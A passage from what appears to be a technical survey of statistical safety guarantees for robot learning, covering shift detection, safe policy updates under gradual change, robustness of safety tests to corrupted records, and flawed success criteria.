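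They acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be difficult. The user could measure the shift with real trials of the same policy, but with enough of those trials, the user could bound the real success rate directly. Basing the allowance on earlier policies avoids these trials but assumes that the simulator is at least as accurate for the new policy.

The allowance is easier to justify when the designer controls the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with a controller that changes after each round of trials. A safety threshold calibrated on the old controller's trials does not cover the new controller, so the method adds a limit on how much the update can change the relevant scores.

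### Detecting a change from the results

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the guarantee itself to detect distribution shifts. If a robot does worse than its bound allows, its environments have probably changed.

1. Train a policy and compute an upper bound on its average cost in environments like the training ones. They use a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that covers a single policy.
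2. Run the policy in n new environments and average the costs.
3. Subtract Hoeffding's margin to get a lower bound on the average cost in the new conditions.
4. Raise the alarm if this lower bound is above the upper bound from training.

If the new conditions are no harder than the training conditions, the probability of an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. A reverse test can be used to conclude that the new conditions are no worse than those in training. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown".

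In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to grasp 500 mugs, with an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate that had a 1% chance of being wrong. The detector was allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, which left a 4% chance of error for the lower bound computed from new trials. After four attempts, Hoeffding's margin is 63 percentage points, so three failures give a lower bound of 12%. This exceeds the 10% upper bound, so the detector raises an alarm. When the mugs were replaced with bowls, it did so after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. It also raised an alarm when the mugs were spread over a larger area, which on the real arm required a range of 0.5 metres.

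Farid and colleagues also flew a drone among obstacles and used a fan to create wind of up to about five metres per second. With the fan at full strength, ten flights were enough to trigger an alarm. The drone's policy received only a depth image, which does not show wind, so a detector that examined the policy's outputs would have missed the change. In another test, they simulated a new arrangement of obstacles that barely affected performance. Two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the data sets as unfamiliar, while the new method flagged 0.1%.

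The method is much slower to detect moderate changes. Ten real flights with smaller gaps between the obstacles gave 81% confidence of a change, short of the required 95%. If the mug policy's failure rate rose to 20%, the detector would need about 160 attempts to have an even chance of detecting it. If the true rate rose from 5% to 10%, the bound would still hold, so the detector would be unlikely ever to detect the change.

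The alarm also comes only after the robot has failed, which is acceptable for plastic cups but not for the heavy crate. Farid and colleagues suggest that future work use predicted costs. Their guarantee covers a single batch of new environments, so checking after every attempt, as in the bowl experiment, can cause more false alarms. A sequential test based on betting would be a natural way to monitor a robot continuously.

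### Wear and other gradual changes

Suppose the cup arm's success rate was 96% in its first week, 94% in the second and 92% in the third, as its gripper pads wore down. A method that pools the data would estimate 94%, but a straight line through the three results predicts 90% for the fourth week. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) chooses policies by this kind of forecast, but without a safety guarantee. The forecast gives the oldest data a negative weight, because a higher early score makes the decline steeper and so lowers the prediction.

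Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, added a safety test. They use importance weights to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past trial, then fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to a future trial. They estimate the uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*, which repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random, adds them back to the fitted values and refits the curve. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance in the future trial is above the current policy's upper bound. As in the earlier algorithms, the search and the test use separate data.

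The method drops the assumption that nothing changes and assumes instead that performance follows a smooth trend. Chandak and colleagues also considered assuming a limit on how fast the environment changes, but this gives very loose bounds. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, a change of only 0.001 in the transition probabilities per trial could move performance by up to 0.38 each time, out of a maximum of 20. After about 50 trials, the bounds would cover the whole range of possible performance.

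Motor friction and battery capacity are examples of properties that can change smoothly, as the guarantee assumes. Sudden damage, a sensor upgrade or a new task would break this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's own actions don't cause the change. A battery that ages with the calendar satisfies this condition, but gripper pads that wear out faster when the policy grips harder do not. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only approximate, because the intervals reach the stated confidence only as the number of trials grows without limit.

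The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the current one in a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests changed over time. The permitted rate was 5%.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with safety test | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
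| Forecast without safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change made the most errors when change was slow. Fast change makes the results vary so much that the test rejects most candidates. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow and the error hard to see, so a workshop can't ignore gradual wear.

Forecasting reduced the improvement over the current policy from 0.85 to 0.62 when nothing changed, but raised it from 0.12 to 0.28 under slow change. Users can check whether past results fit the assumed trend, but a good fit does not rule out a sudden break from that trend later.

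### Corrupted records

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) study how much a few false records can mislead a safety test. They analyse deliberate tampering because a test that withstands the worst case also withstands accidental errors, such as those from a temporary sensor failure.

Their measure, *α-security*, concerns a policy πₑ that is truly worse than the baseline π_b. Suppose k false trials enter the data, and write L for the lower bound that the test then computes for πₑ. The test is secure with constant α if

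Pr( L ≥ ρ(π_b) + α ) < δ,

whatever the false trials contain. In other words, α is how far the user would have to raise the threshold to keep the original error rate. A smaller α means a more robust test. For returns between 0 and 1, an α of 1 or more offers no protection, and Ozisik and Thomas find that standard methods usually have values in this range.

One study tested two methods on a small grid task and a diabetes simulation, with 1,500 genuine trials each. Both methods used Hoeffding's inequality, one with ordinary importance sampling and the other with weighted importance sampling. The new policy was worse than the baseline, and without false trials it almost never passed. One false trial made it pass almost every time with weighted importance sampling, while it took 49, about 3% of the data, with ordinary importance sampling.

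This does not show that ordinary importance sampling is safer. Weighted importance sampling gives more accurate estimates, so its bound was already closer to the threshold and a smaller error could push it over. It also has no exact guarantee, even with clean data.

The defence, called Panacea, caps the importance weights so that no single trial has too much influence. The user chooses α and an upper limit on the number of false trials, and the algorithm calculates the cap. In the diabetes simulation with weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, the bad policy needed 65 false trials to pass instead of one, and in the grid task 150 were not enough.

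The cap can also shrink the weights of genuine trials, which lowers the bound and makes the algorithm keep the baseline more often. The protection also depends on the user's choices. With α = 1, a single false trial still broke the weighted test in the diabetes simulation. In the experiments, Panacea received the true number of false trials, which a real user would have to estimate, perhaps from known error rates in data processing.

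Direct trials are easier to protect against false records because each trial counts equally. If the workshop suspects that up to two of its 92 recorded successes are false, it can count two of them as failures, which lowers the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.860 to 0.836.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A return can be wrong even when every record is accurate. *SPECOLA* (2026), which introduces a tool for evaluating robots against written specifications, examines a simulated task in which an arm puts a chocolate pudding in a basket. One attempt met the limit for success by 0.056 millimetres and another missed it by 14.9 millimetres, although the two results differed by less than the width of the pudding. Two models succeeded in 46 and 26 of 50 attempts, but these figures, and any lower confidence bound calculated from them, depend partly on where the programmers set the limit.

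People can also disagree about whether a trial succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure, and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria before the tests and having someone else apply them, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps. For the cup arm, "the cup stands on the shelf" might become "the whole base of the cup is on the shelf, and the cup is still standing a minute later".

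### Do conditional guarantees give false assurance?

A 95% guarantee does not account for the risk that its assumptions are false. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that customers' kitchens differ enough to invalidate the guarantee. In the worst case, the probability of getting an inadequate policy is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 more than doubles the number of failure-free trials needed, but reduces the total only to 10.1%. Beyond a certain point, time is better spent checking the kitchens than running more trials. Ozisik and Thomas say that mathematical guarantees cannot replace requirements specific to a field, such as medical oversight of diabetes treatment.

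An ordinary success rate depends on the same conditions as a guarantee, but it can be reported without listing them. When a guarantee states its conditions, the user can check them. GS and colleagues tie their certificates to an *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and require the bounds for several noise settings to hold simultaneously. This requires more trials. With ten conditions and a Bonferroni correction, showing a 90% success rate takes at least 51 trials in each, or 510 in total, compared with 29 for a single condition.

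The list also has to include the conditions that matter. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the original tests in the LIBERO benchmark closely resemble the training data. The new version adds changes before and during a trial. A certificate that covers only the starting conditions would not apply if somebody moved the shelf while the arm was reaching for it.

The objection is therefore right about guarantees that reach the user as a single number, but weaker when the user knows the conditions and repeats some of the tests. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four recorded starting positions, which gives a lower bound of about 0.44 on its success rate. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers repeated the test from the same positions and the policy failed all eight trials, including four from positions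 where it had never failed before. Because the researchers could recreate the original starting positions, eight trials were enough to show that the old bound no longer applied.
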